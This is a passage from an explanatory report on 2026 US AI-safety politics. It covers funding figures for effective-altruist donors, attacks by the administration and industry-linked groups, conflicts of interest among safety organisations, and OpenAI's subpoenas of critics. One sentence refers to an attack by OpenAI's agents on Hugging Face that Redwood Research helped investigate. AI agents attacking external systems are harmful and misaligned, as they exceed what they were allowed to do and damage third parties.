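Money for elections soon became much easier to find, but it pays for campaigns, not for drafting a licensing law. FLI could keep making strict demands throughout because it had an endowment.

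### Who got government jobs, and who lost them

Collin Burns lost his post as director of CAISI in April 2026. The only reason on record is officials' complaint that nobody had told them of his appointment, but his previous job at Anthropic probably contributed too. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and it had hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the testing institute's first director. Goldman suggests that those hires may have damaged Anthropic's relations with Trump's technology advisers.

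Neither explanation depends on anything Burns had said about safety, security or the race. His dismissal is therefore better evidence of the consequences of a link to Anthropic than of the consequences of any of the three responses.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had a politically safer background as a veteran of Trump's first administration, but he also left quickly, resigning in July after three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall's departure left CAISI without a permanent head.

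Junior staff have attracted less attention. During Biden's presidency, Horizon fellows paid with Open Philanthropy money worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that handle AI. Some evidence that such placements continued comes from an opponent, the Bull Moose Project. In a summary of its report on effective altruist donors, the populist conservative group complains that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving have "embedded" people in Senate offices, at NIST and in the same three departments.

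The overlap between the two lists is suspicious because the group may have been repeating old information. The overlap doesn't prove that Trump's officials hired anyone. If the complaint is accurate, a fellow in a junior post was less exposed than a director whose appointment made the news.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Attacks on the movement's donors began well before the autumn of 2026. In November 2025 David Sacks, then White House AI czar, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has listed hundreds of groups that want strict AI rules or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange.

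The attacks became much louder after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced on 8 or 9 September 2026 that he was resigning and warned that AI could cause human extinction. His posts drew 173 million views. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI then called for ways to slow development. By 11 September, a senior Pentagon official was publicly disputing Coxon's warning, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

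A few days later a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), the administration objects to this view of AI on the grounds that it would leave America behind China.

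Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, apparently over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains why the movement was easy to attack. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated.

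The movement's concerns still reached federal policy despite the campaign. About two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the accord with the AI companies, and his task force later put Michael himself in charge of setting up incident reporting. Officials evidently could attack the people who had asked for such measures and still adopt weaker versions of them.

Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign started. This doesn't show that the attacks backfired, because they came within about a week of Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' warnings. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, credit the resignation and the warnings with the surge in public attention.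 A single poll also can't show a change unless pollsters had asked the same question before, and the attacks may even have reduced the 63% figure.

### How the Bull Moose Project reached $5.9 billion

The most quoted figure in these attacks comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, which Bull Moose Project published in late April, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic who have "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

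Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds. That is close to the total it has granted to all causes since it began, which InfluenceWatch, a directory run by a conservative research group, put at just over $4 billion in February 2026. InfluenceWatch also says that most of the grants up to 2020 were for scientific research, global health and catastrophic risks, and that their recipients tended to be nonpartisan. Coefficient Giving has since committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

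The remaining $2 billion is harder to trace. The Bull Moose Project counts Bankman-Fried, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings among the network's funders. Hoffman and Hastings are major Democratic donors, so some of the $2 billion is presumably ordinary party donations unrelated to AI.

The description became less accurate as it spread. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's own press release, Buzzetti rounds the sum up to $6 billion and says the groups spent it all "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That description would count a grant to prevent malaria as left-wing spending. The *New York Post* then used the figure as evidence that "doomers" had been spending a fortune.

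| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $519 million | Coefficient Giving | Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and 2025 |
| More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, as reported by Fortune | Several donors' spending on existential risk from AI |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Spending by the whole network, including Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes |
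| $6 billion | Buzzetti | The same spending, presented as support for Democrats and the left |
| $7 billion | Smith | Everything Coefficient Giving has given away, for all causes |

Weiss-Blatt's figure is the best starting point for estimating how much these donors have spent on AI safety. It comes from a critic and is less than a fifth of the Bull Moose Project's. It will soon be out of date because Coefficient Giving's AI grants are growing quickly.

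Most of the $37.8 billion comes from promises by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares. The founders could spend the money on AI safety, medicine or anything else, and the amount depends on what investors will pay for the company.

The group's claims about party politics are better supported. It reports that Moskovitz has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats, and that 99.8% of the wider network's $611 million in political giving also went to Democrats. Buzzetti gives the same percentage for Anthropic's founders, board and employees alone, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong. Even a Republican who doubts the $5.9 billion figure could question whether the movement is nonpartisan when its largest donor gives only to Democrats.

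### Funders the audience doesn't see

Critics have a stronger argument about shared funding than about the total amount. A member of Congress may hear about AI risk from a think tank, a technical evaluator, a journalist and a campaign group, and assume their opinions are independent when the same few donors have funded them all. Each could be sincere and correct, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because donors choose grantees partly for the views those grantees already hold.

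Several press investigations make this complaint. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linked supporters of Anthropic to groups that publish warnings about AI. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked the Tarbell Center, which pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. The piece is hostile and depicts the reporters as stenographers, but readers of those outlets would reasonably want to know who paid for an article.

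*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a more awkward case, that of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is an observer on Anthropic's board, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating method. SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Its downgrades suggest that the ratings aren't simply lenient, but the article argues that these ties are a problem whatever the ratings are. A medical institute would have to disclose similar ties to a drug company even if it criticised the company's drug.

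The stock market listings could make this worse. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's growth depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public. If they do, Redwood would depend on a funder whose new donors got rich from OpenAI shares. Redwood has shown no sign of going easy on OpenAI, but it can't cite its funder as proof of its independence.

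Some organisations are open about their funding, as Transformer is about its money from Coefficient Giving. Others don't meet the standards they set for companies. *The Influence Machine* notes that Public First Action, which lists accountability and transparency as its leading AI issue, passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to its super PACs.

### The accusers' own backers

Tyler Johnston, who directs a watchdog called the Midas Project, investigated who was spreading the attacks. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the watchdog's news site, Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Posts making each of the nine attacks rose sharply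 just after Coxon resigned.

Many of the busiest accounts belonged to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including the super PAC Leading the Future; Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that helps fund it; and Innovation Council Action, another political group close to the industry. The White House and the *All-In* podcast also took part. But Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the safety warnings are marketing for AI companies.

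Johnston's evidence shows that people with money at stake promoted the attacks heavily. It is less convincing as evidence that they coordinated, because dozens of accounts that dislike AI regulation would probably have reacted to the same viral resignation without anyone organising them. He also chose the accounts because they were spreading these arguments, so his analysis can't show how much of the wider criticism came from the industry. He admits that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism.

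A second investigation found better evidence of organisation. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November, identified more than 80 people on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment, but one disclosed it and named Build American AI, an advocacy group connected to Leading the Future.

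Nathan Leamer, who heads that group, was also the expert the *New York Post* quoted when it reported the Bull Moose Project's total. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the *Post* did not tell readers who funds him. The article adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. According to a *Wired* investigation it cites, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's warnings about China.

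Safety groups also recruit influencers. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation of campaigns in which FLI, the British group ControlAI and others worked with content creators to warn about superintelligence. The industry's complaints are hypocritical given its own secrecy, but they still need an answer. Voters should be able to find out who paid for the sponsored videos they watch, whether about China or extinction.

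### Subpoenas from OpenAI

Johnston is not a neutral observer of the AI industry, and OpenAI has given him a personal reason not to be. In 2025 the company sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several of its nonprofit critics. Johnston discussed them on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025). Elon Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and the company defended the demands as a way to find out whether he was behind the criticism.

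A company in a lawsuit can legitimately ask who is funding a campaign against it, and critics of the safety movement ask much the same question. But answering a subpoena costs a nonprofit money even if it received nothing from Musk. A small nonprofit may need a lawyer for weeks of work that a large company would barely notice, and other groups may decide that criticising OpenAI isn't worth the risk.

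This harm came from OpenAI protecting its own interests, not from the Trump administration. Johnston had investigated OpenAI and was adapting animal rights campaigners' tactics to use against AI companies. Speaking about American leadership might not have spared him, because OpenAI's dispute was with people who challenged the company.

### Whether security language protected anyone

Leicht had warned that officials would see through the new label because the requests were the same. But the people behind the 2026 attacks mostly looked up an organisation's donors, staff and partners, and gave little attention to what it was asking for.

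| Organisation | How it argued | What critics held against it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Deterrence, chip security and American competitiveness | The Bull Moose Project calls it part of the donors' infrastructure |
| FLI | Open opposition to the race | The Bull Moose Project puts it on the same list |
| METR | Technical evidence, with no appeal to the race with China | Its links to Anthropic and RAND, and its chief executive's views on immigration |
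| RAND | Decades of defence research | Its federal funding and its work with METR |
| Humans First | Conservative campaigning | Its origins in a Center for AI Safety project |

The first two rows come closest to a test of whether a group's stance affected how critics treated it. The two groups had taken nearly opposite public positions on the race, and the Bull Moose Project treated them alike. FLI's financial independence did not help it either, which suggests that critics cared about a general association with effective altruism as well as particular grants.

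Links to the government could even count against an organisation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom the foundation regards as censors. The foundation objects to METR partly because METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. In 2025 some advocates had hoped that partners with defence experience would reassure conservatives, but the foundation saw such partners as the same officials and experts it already distrusted.

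The comparison is incomplete because critics choose well-known targets and nobody has counted the groups they left alone. Security language might have protected some smaller organisations from attack, and it may have eased private conversations with officials who ignore posts on X. The attacks so far have also harmed reputations more than funding, since Coefficient Giving's grants kept growing after the Bull Moose Project published its report.

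The security argument helped bills more than it helped the groups behind them. Republicans could vote to track smuggled chips without having to defend Dustin Moskovitz. The Chip Security Act kept its Republican supporters throughout the campaign against effective altruism, and Senator Tim Scott backed it less than three months after the Pentagon's post.
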